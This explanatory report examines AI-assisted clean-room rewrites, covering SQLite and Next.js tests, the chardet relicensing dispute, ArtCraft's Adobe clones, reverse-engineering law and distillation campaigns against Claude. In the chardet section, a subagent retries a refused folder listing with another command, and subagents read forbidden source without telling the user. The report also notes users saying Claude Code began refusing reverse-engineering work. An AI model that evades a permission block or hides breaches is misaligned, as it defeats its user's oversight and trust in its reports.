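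Tests also miss behaviour that nobody thought to check. Faulkner's agent sometimes wrote plausible code that did not match what Next.js did, and some faults appeared only in a real browser. According to Netlify, when Next.js refreshes a stored page, the host has to replace the page and a matching data file at the same moment, or the website may misbehave. An outsider could easily overlook this requirement, which the documentation on caching and hosting did not mention until recently.

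SQLite's tests specify its behavior in unusual detail, with about 590 lines of test code for every line of the program. Its developers consider it relatively easy to write a database that handles valid requests on a working computer, so many of the tests simulate problems. One set makes the program's first request for memory fail, then its second, and so on until the operation finishes without a failure. Others simulate a power cut during a write or corrupt a few bytes of a database file. An agent given only tests of ordinary queries could pass them all and still produce a database that loses users' data in a power cut.

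Even SQLite's tests leave gaps. One of its suites achieves 100 percent branch coverage, so every decision point in the core program goes both ways at least once during testing. The researcher Manuel Rigger has still found many cases in which SQLite computed a wrong answer. The coverage figure also applies only to the original code. A program rebuilt from the tests makes its decisions in different places, and the tests may never reach some of them.

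Copyright protects much of what tests leave out, above all the code itself. A program written independently from the tests will tend to pass them but have a different structure and often a different speed. If it also shares oddities with the original that no test checks, someone may have had access to more than the tests, which is why Intel pointed to similar errors in NEC's microcode. Black-box observation can also explain some shared oddities, so they are a reason to ask where they came from, not proof of copying.

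### Owners who keep their tests private

SQLite divides its tests between public and private suites. The original suite of 51,445 test cases is in the public domain. TH3, the suite with full branch coverage, has 50,362 cases and is proprietary. So is dbsqlfuzz, a tool that alters queries and database files together and tries hundreds of millions of combinations a day. TH3 uses only SQLite's published interfaces, so a developer who had a copy could presumably run it against a rebuilt SQLite. According to Gergely, SQLite sells its advanced tests as a service to customers who care especially about correctness. This arrangement predates coding agents, so it was not designed as a defence against them.

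On 25 February 2026 Willison mistook a joke for a real plan when he reported that tldraw, a drawing library whose licence requires payment for production use, was moving its tests to a private repository, apparently because of vinext. He then added a correction. The proposal's author explained that moving the tests would slow down development and that tldraw's value lay in making good product decisions. The project had also jokingly proposed translating its source code into Traditional Chinese to make it harder for agents to replicate.

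Gergely still regards private tests as an obvious defence for companies that sell services around open-source code. The defence is weak wherever outsiders can run the program, because they can record its behaviour and write their own tests, which agents make easy. Private tests would best protect behaviour that is hard to trigger from outside, such as recovery from a power cut.

Private tests would, however, give an agent better evidence about provenance. Finding Next.js's tests in a user's folder shows very little, because anyone can download them. A copy of TH3 is more informative because outsiders have to buy access to it. The user may well have paid for that access, so the agent has no grounds to refuse, but it can ask how the user got the tests.

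### What a narrow request says about intent

Carlini's and Faulkner's projects together took roughly 2,800 sessions. A typical session had a small task, no memory of earlier sessions, and tests based on a program somebody else wrote. A user dividing up a stolen program would send requests that looked the same, so these features don't change the odds that a particular project is dishonest.

One objection is that the agents in both projects could easily learn what they were building from the notes, the prompt or the module's name, whereas a user with something to hide would remove such clues. But missing notes are weak evidence of concealment, since Carlini had to tell the agents to keep them and another developer may not bother.

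These requests are also likely to become more common. Chris Lattner, who created the Swift programming language and the LLVM compiler tools, reviewed the code of Carlini's compiler and observed that AI is taking over the manual work of rewriting and translating software (Willison, 2026, *The Claude C Compiler*). An agent asked only to make tests pass should normally do so, and should base any doubts on what it finds in the files, such as a confidentiality notice or a licence that forbids the work.

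## The chardet rewrite and a model that already knew the code

The models that Carlini and Faulkner used had very probably seen similar software in training. The same problem came up in March 2026 in a public dispute over chardet, a Python library. Its maintainer, Dan Blanchard, had rewritten it with Anthropic's model Claude and changed the licence. Its original author, Mark Pilgrim, said Blanchard had no right to do so.

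### A new version under a new licence

Chardet guesses which character encoding a piece of text uses, for instance whether its bytes stand for Japanese or Western European letters. Pilgrim created it in 2006 by converting code from Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, into Python. He left public life online in 2011, and Blanchard took over the following year. The library gets more than 130 million downloads a month.

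Chardet came with the LGPL, a "copyleft" licence that lets people use, change and share the code but requires anyone who distributes a modified version to keep it under the same licence. The MIT licence, which Blanchard chose for version 7.0, requires little more than keeping the copyright notice on copies. The code had always been public, so there was no secret to protect. The question was whether version 7.0 was a modified version of the old program, still covered by the LGPL, or a new program that Blanchard could license as he liked.

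Blanchard had wanted to drop the LGPL for years, because it kept chardet out of Python's standard library. *The relicensing of chardet* (Corbet, 2026) quotes him as saying in 2021 that he would change the licence if he could but saw no way to. The old design had also become slow. According to Blanchard, version 6.0 raised accuracy on his test files from 65 to 88 percent but cut speed from 55 files a second to 11.

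The rewrite took five days. Blanchard has given different figures for the speedup. The release notes gave a 30-fold improvement and 98.1 percent accuracy, according to a reader who quotes them in the comments under Corbet's article. In a later account, Blanchard gave 41-fold in one place and almost 50-fold in another. The licence question does not depend on which figure is right, but even the lowest suggests that the new program works differently inside.

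Meeker's *The Chardet Controversy* dates the release to 2 March. Two days later Pilgrim reappeared and posted a complaint on the project's GitHub page titled "No right to relicense this project".

### What Claude was told and which files it opened

Blanchard replied that he had started in an empty repository with no access to the old source code. He later published the session transcripts and a log of each time old code reached the model, which show that the separation was less complete than he had said.

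Blanchard told Claude not to use code under the LGPL or the related GPL, not to look at the existing chardet, and to start from scratch. He required the same name and public interface so that programs using chardet would keep working. He also set Claude Code to ask him before running any commands except version-control ones. The log records five episodes.

| Date | Old material | Who started it | What Claude took from it |
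|---|---|---|---|
| 25 February | The folder containing the old code | A subagent | Nothing, because Blanchard blocked it |
| 25 February | `charsets.py` | Blanchard | Which encodings belong to which era |
| 25 February | `create_language_model.py` and `languages.py` | Blanchard | Character substitutions, and which languages use which encodings |
| 26 February | `__init__.py` from two old versions | Claude, after Blanchard asked for a speed comparison | Names and types of the function's parameters |
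| 27 February | `universaldetector.py` and `__init__.py`, in full | Subagents | A default value, a table of replacement encoding names, function signatures |

In the first episode, a subagent asked permission to list every file in the old folder. When Blanchard refused, it tried to list the folder with a different command. The attempts stopped only after he moved the new repository so that it was no longer next to the old one.

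The last episode worried Blanchard most. By then Claude had written the part that detects encodings and was adding support for options from version 6.0. Nobody asked it to read the old source, but its subagents fetched the files from GitHub to see how the options behaved, so all 567 lines of `universaldetector.py` were in the model's context while it wrote new code. That file shows how the old program divided the work among its detectors. According to the version history, Blanchard wrote 510 of the lines, Pilgrim wrote 32 and other people wrote 25.

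Blanchard also lists what Claude never opened, including the individual detectors and their character frequency tables. Claude did search the old language models for encoding names.

### What the model could recite

Claude knew a good deal about those files even without opening them. Blanchard asked it to describe the old chardet in as much detail as it could, without searching the web or running commands. It explained how chardet sorted every possible byte into classes and used a table to decide what each class could follow. It then traced two bytes through the rules for three encodings and concluded that they were invalid in one, made a Chinese character in another, and were possible but unlikely in the third.

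The description also contained errors. Claude left out three detectors, misremembered how the others were related, got a formula wrong, and made up names for some intermediate states that the real code identifies only by number.

Blanchard takes these errors as evidence that the model cannot reliably reconstruct the source. But he asked for a description of the whole design, and a model might reproduce one well-known function more accurately than it can summarise a project. The result is also awkward for him because Claude remembered the design best, and copying a program's detailed structure can infringe copyright even if no line is the same.

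### What JPlag measures

Blanchard's main evidence that the new code is independent came from JPlag, a tool for detecting plagiarism in programming assignments. JPlag converts each program into a sequence of tokens, which stand for elements such as an import or a function call, then looks for runs of tokens that appear in both programs. Because it ignores variable names and layout, it still detects copying when someone has renamed everything in the program.

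JPlag reports an average similarity, which accounts for the length of both programs, and a maximum, which is the matching share of whichever program overlaps more. Between versions 6.0 and 7.0, Blanchard found an average of 0.04 percent and a maximum of 1.30 percent. Most earlier pairs of consecutive releases averaged more than 80 percent. The overlap with 7.0 was 47 tokens in three places. Two were routine code for importing modules and reading command-line options, and the third was a false match between a list of languages and some unrelated settings.

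The average can mislead. Versions 5.2 and 6.0 averaged only 3.3 percent, even though the detection code was unchanged and Blanchard himself considers 6.0 a derivative of 5.2. He had added so much other material that the old code was a small fraction of the total. The maximum for that pair was 80 percent, so the 1.30 percent maximum for version 7.0 is much better evidence than its 0.04 percent average.

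Even the maximum is weak evidence about copying that changes the order or form of the code. Corbet gives the example of a model translating chardet into Lisp, a very different programming language. A similarity checker would find almost no overlap, yet most people would agree that the translation derived from the original. Users can also easily ask a model to write the same program in another style.

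A second tool, Copydetect, compares short stretches of code file by file. It found a 10 percent match between the old `universaldetector.py` and its replacement, including a table that pairs equivalent encodings, such as "ascii" with "Windows-1252". None of JPlag's three matches included this table. Blanchard argues that anyone working from the Unicode specification would arrive at it independently. But according to his log, the subagents took a table of replacement names from `universaldetector.py` on 27 February. The pairs may be facts that nobody can own, and compatibility may require them, but Claude probably did not arrive at them independently.

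Blanchard's third measure was Git's record of who last changed each line, which lists Pilgrim for 1,207 lines of version 6.0 and none of 7.0. Paraphrasing the whole program would also leave no lines under Pilgrim's name.

The comparison of the two designs is more persuasive. The old program ran dozens of detectors side by side, each reading the bytes one at a time and keeping its own score. The new one passes the text through 12 stages, each of which either gives an answer or narrows the list of candidates. American courts compare structure as well as wording. Under a test from Computer Associates v. Altai (1992), they break a program into levels of abstraction, filter out ideas, standard techniques and anything the task requires, and compare what is left. Blanchard found the same basic techniques in encoding detectors from Firefox, Google and IBM, which suggests that the task requires them.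 However, he applied the test to his own work, and no court has reviewed his conclusion.

### Three ways the old code could get in

The old chardet could have influenced the new one through Blanchard's knowledge, the files Claude opened, and Claude's training data. An agent can address each of these influences differently.

Blanchard had worked on the old code for more than a decade. He wrote the requirements for the new program, helped design it and reviewed all of it. He says he used Claude partly to keep his habits from shaping the code. His messages showed Claude that he had written much of the original and wanted to replace it, but Claude could not tell whether a particular design choice came from Pilgrim's code or from general experience. A maintainer's expertise is no reason for suspicion. Willison (2026), in *Can coding agents relicense open source through a “clean room” implementation*,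 recalls a comment that it would be absurd if volunteering on a library barred Blanchard from ever writing another one.

Claude could easily have noticed which files it was opening, since it had to name each one. The subagents' reading of the source on 27 February was a mistake whatever the copyright position, because Blanchard had asked for the separation and would need it as evidence. One subagent's prompt, as Blanchard quotes it, said only "Research chardet 6.x compat params". If the parent agent did not pass on the ban, the subagent may not have known about it. A parent agent should repeat such a ban in every subagent's prompt, and an agent should understand that a ban on a local folder also covers the same files on GitHub. The subagents could probably have answered the question from the published documentation, which another subagent did consult, and by testing the old version without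 reading its code. Once the subagents had read the source, Claude should have told Blanchard immediately. Blanchard also blames himself for not setting up stricter guardrails.

Training data is a harder problem because a model has no record connecting a line it writes to a file it learned from. Claude could have told Blanchard at the start that it knew chardet well and so could not act as an implementer who had never seen it. Telling Claude to ignore what it remembers may help, but Blanchard accepts that this guarantees nothing. A separate session could compare the finished program with the original without showing the original to the agent that writes the code. Refusing would make little sense, since models have learned from practically every popular open-source library and would have to refuse every such rewrite. Training data matters least in disputes over secrecy, because the secret code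 was usually never published.

### The case for and against the rewrite

Pilgrim argued that the LGPL requires modified code to stay under the LGPL, and that calling the new version a complete rewrite was irrelevant because the maintainers had "ample exposure" to the original. He added that using a "fancy code generator" gave them no extra rights. Blanchard's log later strengthened his case by showing that the model had learned the old design and that subagents had read old source code against instructions. The release also kept the old name, interface and version numbering, so it looked like the next version of Pilgrim's program.

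Seeing code is different from copying it, which weakens Pilgrim's case. The LGPL applies only if version 7.0 contains or adapts copyright-protected material from the earlier versions. Richard Fontana, who co-wrote the LGPL's third version, commented that nobody, including Pilgrim, had identified any such material. Willison quotes the comment, and Meeker, a lawyer who specialises in open-source licences, thinks Fontana is probably right about copyright.

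Blanchard never claimed to have run a clean room. He replied to Pilgrim that a clean room is "a means to an end, not the end itself", and that he could show by measurement that the result was independent. Courts have accepted products made without a clean room, as in Sony v. Connectix. He also says that courts upheld the IBM BIOS clones, but IBM never sued over the Phoenix BIOS. He points out that he wrote most of the old code Claude opened and may license his own work however he likes. That argument covers all of `charsets.py`, but not the 57 lines of `universaldetector.py` that other people wrote. Some of the lines credited to him may also be reworked versions of Pilgrim's.

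Armin Ronacher, a well-known Python developer, accepts the rewrite in *AI And The Ship of Theseus* (2026), but admits to being very biased, having wanted chardet under a different licence for years. The title refers to the old puzzle about whether a ship is still the same after its owners have replaced every plank. Ronacher thinks chardet is an easier case because Blanchard threw away all the code and started again, so the result is a new ship with the old name. But Ronacher believed that the agent had seen only the interface and the tests. The log disproves that, although the design is in fact new.

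Willison also leans towards accepting the rewrite but calls the arguments on both sides "entirely credible". He had noticed in Blanchard's published plan that Claude had consulted `charsets.py`, and he doubted whether a model trained on a program could produce a defensible clean-room version of it. Willison and Ronacher first gave their views on 5 March, before Blanchard published the full log.

Keeping the name caused much of the anger. Meeker thinks it may have been a strategic mistake, because it invited confusion with the earlier versions, but says names are usually a matter for trademark law. Blanchard might do well under trademark law, since the chardet that people knew in 2026 was perhaps as much his work as anyone's. Corbet suggests that a new module called "detectchar" would have drawn far fewer objections. Blanchard agrees, but he kept the name so users would get the faster version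 with their next update. He says many projects would never have switched to a new package.

Meeker also suggests that an AI can act as a neutral party between the person who writes the specification and the person who implements it. That would be more convincing if the model had never seen the program. Claude could describe chardet from memory, so it was hardly neutral here.

Many critics worried more about the precedent than about chardet itself. Someone could have one session describe a copyleft program and a second session rewrite it from that description, then release the result under any licence. Blanchard considers this a legitimate concern, but replies that reimplementation has long been lawful and AI has only made it easy. Ronacher, who dislikes the GPL, says that copyleft relied on rewriting being difficult. Corbet warns that if a model's rewrite is enough to remove a copyleft licence,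 other software licences may be at risk too. The legality of such a rewrite would still depend largely on whether the first session's description paraphrased the original code.

### What Doe v. GitHub decided

As far as Blanchard knows, no court has ruled on a rewrite made with AI, but the Ninth Circuit ruled on a coding model's output in September 2026. Programmers who had published open-source code on GitHub sued GitHub, its owner Microsoft, and OpenAI over Copilot, an assistant trained on public code. They alleged that Copilot sometimes reproduced their code "essentially verbatim" without the copyright notices and licence terms. They relied on a section of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act that forbids intentionally removing or altering such information.

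The programmers lost the appeal. In *Doe v. GitHub, Inc*, Miller (2026) accepted that they faced enough risk of harm to sue, but held that Copilot does not remove notices from existing copies. By the programmers' own account, it creates new works that never contained the notices. CCIA's *Doe v. Github* (2026) quotes the court's conclusion that leaving the notices out of a similar work is insufficient. CCIA, an industry association that had filed a brief supporting the companies, acknowledges that similarity can still be circumstantial evidence that somebody removed a notice.

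The court did not decide whether training on the code was lawful. The programmers also had a theory about the code that went into the models, but the court held that they had forfeited it. Law360's *9th Circ. Backs OpenAI, Microsoft Win Over Source Code Suit* explains that they had not given enough notice that they wanted to pursue it. The association's headline that the ruling "saves AI training" therefore goes too far. Mullin (2026), in *Victory! Appeals Court Rejects Expansive New Copyright Claim*, more accurately describes the ruling as a refusal to stretch a narrow provision, although Mullin's employer, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, had also filed a brief. The appeal did not cover the programmers' two contract claims. By then their complaint had no ordinary copyright infringement claim, so the court had no occasion to decide whether near-identical output infringes.

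Rulings on other kinds of training material have not settled the matter. A California judge held that Meta's training on books was fair use, but the authors who sued asked for permission to appeal because other rulings had diverged, according to Law360's *Meta AI Order Offers Novel Question For 9th Circ., Authors Say*. The Third Circuit ruled against a legal research start-up in a dispute over Westlaw's content. Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reports that the court stressed this was not a generative AI case.

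The Copilot ruling helps Blanchard only a little. If Claude reproduced part of the old chardet from memory, leaving out the LGPL notice would probably not violate that section of the Act, but the passage could still infringe copyright. An agent that opens a file and copies half of it into a new one without its notice comes much closer to violating the section.

### A project that moved the other way

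Asahi Linux, which makes Linux run on Apple's newer Macs, moved from the MIT licence to the GPL in November 2026. Slashdot's *Asahi Linux Drops MIT and Goes Full GPL* (2026) links the change to "license laundering" done with language models. According to the Russian news item *Проект Asahi Linux меняет лицензию с MIT на GPL* (2026), makers of commercial clones had taken unfinished code from the developers' personal repositories. Some published it without credit, and some used AI tools to rewrite it and hide its origin.

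The news item is only partly right that the MIT licence permits this, because anyone who copies a substantial part of the code must keep the copyright notice. The GPL also requires modified versions to be shared on the same terms. Neither licence restricts the rewritten code if it is legally a new work, so Asahi's change will deter such rewrites only if courts treat them as derivatives.

Blanchard named the program he was replacing, told Claude to avoid the old code, and published the transcripts, so an agent had no good reason to refuse him. If a user instead asks an agent to rewrite somebody else's file so that nobody will recognise the code, the purpose is to hide its source. If the file is under the MIT licence, the agent can offer to adapt the code openly and keep the notice. If the user insists on hiding the source, the agent should decline.

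## ArtCraft's replacements for Adobe's applications

The disputes about chardet and Next.js concerned licences and credit because their code was public. Adobe keeps the code of its applications private. In October 2026 Brandon Thomas, who runs a company called ArtCraft, used an agent to imitate Adobe applications, including Photoshop and Premiere. He released early versions of seven programs and called them clean-room replacements.

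### Seven programs and how finished they are

Thomas announced the programs on 3 October. He wrote them in Rust with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, which was released on 22 September. If he used that model from the start, the first versions took at most eleven days. Popular AI's *ArtCraft review* (2026) matches PhotoCraft to Photoshop, LightCraft to Lightroom, VectorCraft to Illustrator, FilmCraft to Premiere Pro, EffectCraft to After Effects, DesignCraft to InDesign and PdfCraft to Acrobat Pro. Programs for documents, spreadsheets, presentations and computer-aided design followed within ten days. By late November, ArtCraft's *Capable open source tools* listed seventeen applications, many still marked "early alpha" or "in development".

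Thomas has worked in the industry for 15 years and used Rust for about ten, according to Pixel Magazine's *ArtCraft quer clonar o Creative Cloud da Adobe com IA e Rust* (2026). Creative Bloq's *I tried those free AI-coded Adobe Creative Cloud clones* reports that he started the project out of frustration with Adobe's subscription prices and cancellation fees.

The developer first aimed to match every Adobe feature within a month. InfoQ's *Developer behind the AI-Built Adobe Clones* (2026) reports that he then told Hacker News, a programmers' forum, that the project was nowhere near ready. According to the project's roadmap, it was 45 percent ready for real work and needed an estimated 2,300 to 4,100 more hours of agent time to reach full parity. Earlier estimates of readiness were higher because they counted how many Photoshop features PhotoCraft had, not how well they worked.

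Tedium's *What ArtCraft’s Vibe-Coded Apps Say About Adobe* (2026) describes the programs as small and fast, with rough menus and colour pickers. Popular AI's review reports that PhotoCraft worked for real image editing and VectorCraft for ordinary drawing, but that EffectCraft and DesignCraft broke down in professional use. PhotoCraft's biggest weakness was handling complicated PSD files, Photoshop's own format.

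That seems to contradict ArtCraft's *PhotoCraft* page, which advertises that 134 of 135 real-world PSD files "round-trip byte for byte", meaning that PhotoCraft can open a file and save an identical copy. But a program can pass that test by copying the parts it does not recognise, as the open-source library psd-tools does. The test shows that PhotoCraft preserves a designer's file, but not that it displays the file correctly or lets the designer edit every part.

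### What is known about the process

ArtCraft says it worked from public specifications and from observing Adobe's software, without copying code or artwork. Guadamuz cautioned on 9 October that outsiders did not yet know how much of the code Claude had written, or whether the clean-room claim would stand up. Blanchard's first account of the chardet rewrite was partly wrong on the same point. Thomas describes the material that went in, but does not say whether he kept the sessions that studied Adobe's programs separate from those that wrote the new ones, as Phoenix did with its engineers.

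Training data is probably less of a problem than it was for chardet, because Adobe keeps its code private. Claude may still have learned how to read PSD files from open-source programs. When Guadamuz asked Opus 5.5 about its abilities, it answered that it cannot always tell whether its code resembles code from its training. A model's account of itself is weak evidence, but nothing in the chardet case contradicts that answer.

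Nothing in these accounts suggests that Claude should have refused. Thomas named the programs he wanted to replace and described a lawful way to do it. Wanting to undercut an expensive product is an ordinary commercial motive.

### Specifications, observation and decompiled code

A project like ArtCraft can learn about the original program from three main sources.

| Source | What a developer learns | Position under copyright | Other risks |
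|---|---|---|---|
| Published specification | Whatever the owner chose to document, such as a file layout | Anyone may implement the facts; copying the document's text may infringe | Terms attached to the document; patents |
| Black-box observation | What the program does, and what its saved files contain | Functions are free to imitate | Licence terms, especially in the US; patents |
| Decompiled code | How the program works inside, including its algorithms | Decompiling copies the code, so it needs permission or an exception | Licence terms, trade secrets and technical locks; patents |

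In Europe, the SAS ruling put file formats outside software copyright but left open whether a format could qualify as a work under general copyright law. Davey (2013), in *Reverse engineering and copyright in programming languages and data file formats*, reports that when the case returned to England, the High Court took the provisional view that a format probably could not qualify.

Guadamuz points out that decompilation loses the original comments, variable names and structure, so the result is unlikely to share any code with the original. That makes copying harder to detect, but doesn't make it lawful.

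Developers can also start from someone else's open-source program. In *ag-psd*, Vasyanator describes a Rust library for PSD files that Claude mostly wrote by converting an existing TypeScript library, using that library's test files to check the result. This requires nothing from Adobe, but the converted code has to follow the original library's licence.

### Licences that forbid reverse engineering

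Software licences often forbid reverse engineering. In a mailing-list message, Prokoudine (2013) quoted Adobe's licence for its Photoshop developer kit, which barred users from reverse engineering, decompiling or disassembling any part of the kit. Under another Adobe clause quoted in the same message, developers whose local law allowed decompilation for interoperability (making programs work together) were to ask Adobe for the information first. These terms are old, and the first covered the kit, not Photoshop itself. An agent should rely on the licence its user accepted rather than a clause it remembers from training.

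In 2013 the English High Court held that the EU's protection for observing and testing a program allowed World Programming to study SAS's software in ways that went beyond its licence. Decompilation for interoperability has stricter conditions. The information must not already be readily available, and the developer may not use it to write a program substantially similar in its expression. In 2021 the European Court of Justice also accepted decompilation to correct errors, but that would not help someone building a rival product. *À quelles conditions décompiler un logiciel ?* (Wery, 2021) sets out the constraints that apply to such error correction.

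Under these rules, a European developer working on PhotoCraft might be able to justify decompiling the part of Photoshop that saves an undocumented kind of data, because PhotoCraft has to exchange files with Photoshop. They could hardly justify decompiling a blur filter, because PhotoCraft can open Photoshop's files without blurring images in exactly the same way.

American law has no general rule that overrides a licence in this way. Fair use may excuse disassembly under copyright law, but the owner can still sue for breach of contract. In Bowers v. Baystate (2003), a federal appeals court enforced a licence that banned reverse engineering.

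In a recent English case, one company accepted the licence and another built the product. LzLabs wanted to run programs written for IBM mainframes on other computers. Its subsidiary Winsopia took a licence for IBM's software and agreed in 2013 to do research and testing for LzLabs. According to Jones Day's *UK Court Rules on Reverse Engineering of Mainframe Software* (2025), the court found that Winsopia used the software solely to help LzLabs develop its product. The defendants said they had clean-room procedures to keep within the licence, but the High Court held in 2025 that Winsopia had broken it and that LzLabs was liable for procuring the breach. *Reverse-engineering and disassembly of IBM mainframe software in breach of software licence* (Armstrong and Sainter, 2025) treats the judgment as guidance on the limits of the European exceptions, which Britain has kept.

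A clean room can therefore show that the second team copied no code, but it does not excuse the first team's breach of contract. If an agent reads in its notes that another session disassembled a program whose licence forbids disassembly, it should raise the problem even if its own session never opened the program.

### Tools that study an application without its source

An agent can now do the first team's work with little expert help. Walled Culture's *As predicted, it’s happening* describes REA, short for "Reverse Engineer Anything", an open-source tool that connects a coding agent to programs for inspecting other software. A user asks the agent to investigate a feature of an application. The agent examines the application on the user's computer, explains how the feature works, with evidence, and can then build a version for the user's own project.

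REA works without the source code, but it isn't limited to black-box observation. It can inspect compiled programs, usually by disassembling or decompiling them. It can also inspect JavaScript applications, many of which reach the user with code that an agent can read directly. If the same session then writes the replacement, nothing separates the implementer from the original, although Walled Culture presents tools like REA as doing the hard work of clean-room reverse engineering.

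Developers use the term "clean room" loosely even for work with an obvious technical purpose. Willison (2026) quotes the developer of Paint.NET, a Windows image editor, who had Claude write a substitute for Microsoft's Direct2D graphics component so that Paint.NET would work on Wine, software that runs Windows programs on Linux. The developer calls the result both "clean-room" and "reverse-engineered", and admits that he can't review all 180,000 lines. An agent that finds the words "clean room" in a project's notes should check the notes for details of who read which material.

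Security researchers, repairers and people maintaining abandoned software need the same tools, so an agent shouldn't treat REA on a user's computer as evidence of infringement. However, some users reported at the end of October that Claude Code had started refusing reverse-engineering work.

### Two ways to learn the same file format

Suppose a user gives an agent a page of notes, some sample files and this request: "Write a Rust function that reads the first 26 bytes of a PSD file and returns the image's size and colour mode. Follow the notes and make the tests pass." According to the notes, the file begins with the characters "8BPS", a version number and six empty bytes, followed by the number of channels, the height, the width, the number of bits per channel and a code for the colour mode.

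All of this is in Adobe (2019), the specification of Photoshop file formats that Adobe provides so that other developers can read and write the files. An earlier session could have copied the facts from there, or it could have decompiled the part of Photoshop that opens files and written down the same fields in the same order. The request, notes, tests and finished function could be identical whichever source the session used.

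In the second case, the earlier session may well have broken the law. It copied Photoshop's code to learn what Adobe had already published, so the European exception for interoperability would not apply. An American fair use defence would be weak too, because disassembly was not the only way to get the information. But the agent writing the function would still be using public facts about a file format. It should write the function, because refusing would not protect anything Adobe keeps secret.

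Other parts of the format are harder. The specification describes how Photoshop stores data but not how to interpret it. It does not document the data for duotone images, which printers make with two inks, or the newer format for cloud documents. PhotoDemon's *PSD support now available* (2019) calls the specification "full of errors", and psd-tools' *Contributing* guide calls it "far from complete". An honest developer has to fill the gaps, perhaps by saving one picture twice with a single setting changed and comparing the two files.

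Notes that go beyond Adobe's specification are therefore weak evidence of decompilation. Memory addresses are much stronger evidence, as are function names such as "FUN_00401a30", which decompilers generate when the real names are missing. If an agent sees these, it should ask why the user needed the code and whether the information was available elsewhere. If the notes are a decompiled image filter and the user wants it rewritten line by line in Rust, the agent should decline unless the user has the owner's permission or another right to copy the code. It can instead offer to write a filter from published techniques and the user's own before-and-after images.

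The agent that prepares the notes can prevent much of this doubt by recording the source of each fact, such as a page of the specification or a comparison of two sample files. A dishonest user could invent these references, but Adobe's specification is public, so the next agent can check some of them.

### Is software copyright ending?

Walled Culture argued on 4 November that copyright in commercial software is becoming "moot", because agents have removed the cost that once limited clean-room work to major projects. ArtCraft's missing features barely affect this argument, because later versions can add them.

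The argument is stronger economically than legally. Copyright never stopped competitors from writing new code with the same functions, so it has not lost that power. It still covers Adobe's code, icons and artwork. ArtCraft promises "the menus, shortcuts, panels and tools your hands already know", but menus have weak protection in the United States. In Lotus v. Borland (1995), an appeals court held that a spreadsheet's menu commands were an uncopyrightable method of operation.

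AI has made reverse engineering cheaper. Mandel, Grimmelmann and colleagues (2026) argue in *Cheap AI-Assisted Reverse Engineering and What It Will Do* that the law generally allows reverse engineering but has relied on its difficulty to separate it from copying and theft. As reverse engineering becomes easy, disputes will put pressure on trade secret law, contracts, the rules on technical locks and computer misuse law, as well as copyright.

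Each of these legal protections covers only part of a product. Trade secret law covers Adobe's unpublished source code, but not what someone lawfully works out from a program they bought. A licence binds those who accept it, so it would not normally bind a developer who read only public documents. Trademark law restricts the use of Adobe's names, so Thomas has good reason to choose new ones. A patent can block even clean-room work, but only if it covers the technique used and has not expired. A careful competitor could respect all of these protections and still take many of Adobe's customers.

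In October, ArtCraft had not yet shown that it could do so, and Popular AI advised readers to test copies of their own projects before cancelling their Adobe subscriptions. But PhotoCraft had reached version 0.8.2 within ten days of the announcement, so that advice may soon be out of date.

Guadamuz said in October that litigation would not surprise him, and in early November Walled Culture still wrote of lawsuits as something to expect. If Adobe sues, ArtCraft's best evidence would be session records showing what Claude read before it wrote each part.

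## Copying a proprietary AI model through many accounts

ArtCraft says it learned what Adobe's applications do partly by observing them from outside. A company can copy an AI model in a similar way, by sending it many questions and training another model on the answers. The original model is the proprietary system, and each question is one small piece of a split task.

### How distillation works

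Engineers call this distillation. Developers train a weaker "student" model to give answers similar to those of a stronger "teacher" model. They don't need the teacher's weights, the numbers a model learns in training, which its owner usually keeps secret. *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals as chip curbs bite* (2026), a Reuters investigation carried by AsiaOne, describes a small example from 2024. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, translated them with another OpenAI model and assembled 10,750 training examples in two languages. They used these to further train a model from Alibaba, a Chinese technology company.

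AI companies routinely distil their own models to make versions that are cheaper to run. The *Issue Brief* (2026) from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, calls distillation authorised if it happens inside one company or under an open model's permissive licence. Adversarial distillation usually means collecting a model's answers covertly, often in breach of its owner's terms. People doing this may ask the model for step-by-step solutions, corrections to a piece of reasoning, or grades with explanations. The brief acknowledges that all these requests also have innocent uses. A student checking homework wants worked solutions, and a company choosing between two chatbots may ask a third model to grade their answers.

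### The campaigns Anthropic reported in February 2026

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese AI developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so the developers went through resellers that run large networks of accounts.

| Developer | Exchanges | Abilities sought |
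|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | More than 150,000 | Reasoning; grading answers against a rubric; censorship-safe alternatives to politically sensitive questions |
| Moonshot AI | More than 3.4 million | Coding and data analysis; reasoning and tool use by agents; operating a computer; interpreting images |
| MiniMax | More than 13 million | Coding by agents; using and coordinating tools |

The totals average just under 700 exchanges per account, which a heavy user of a coding agent could easily reach. Anthropic also published an approximate example of the prompts, in which the user tells Claude to act as an expert data analyst and give insights based on real data, with complete reasoning. Any business might send that prompt, but Anthropic received variations of it tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts, all aimed at the same narrow ability.

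Other signals came from the accounts. DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods and sent similar traffic at coordinated times. Metadata from Moonshot's requests matched the public profiles of its senior staff. The timing of MiniMax's campaign matched its published product plans. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. Anthropic noticed this campaign before MiniMax had released the model it was training.

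The repetition and shared payments are good evidence that somebody was coordinating the accounts. Outsiders have less evidence of who it was, because Anthropic has not published the underlying records. Anthropic also had a political interest in the story, since it used the same post to argue for limits on chip exports to China. But according to Lawfare, a website on national security law, OpenAI and Google also reported distillation attacks in the same month, including one of 100,000 queries to Google's Gemini.

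### From company complaints to a government accusation

The White House took up the accusation in an April memo (Axios, *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets*, 2026). In June, Anthropic told two senators about a larger campaign, which it attributed to operators affiliated with Alibaba. *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* (Freifeld, 2026) reports that the campaign involved almost 25,000 accounts and more than 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June. That is more than the three earlier campaigns combined.

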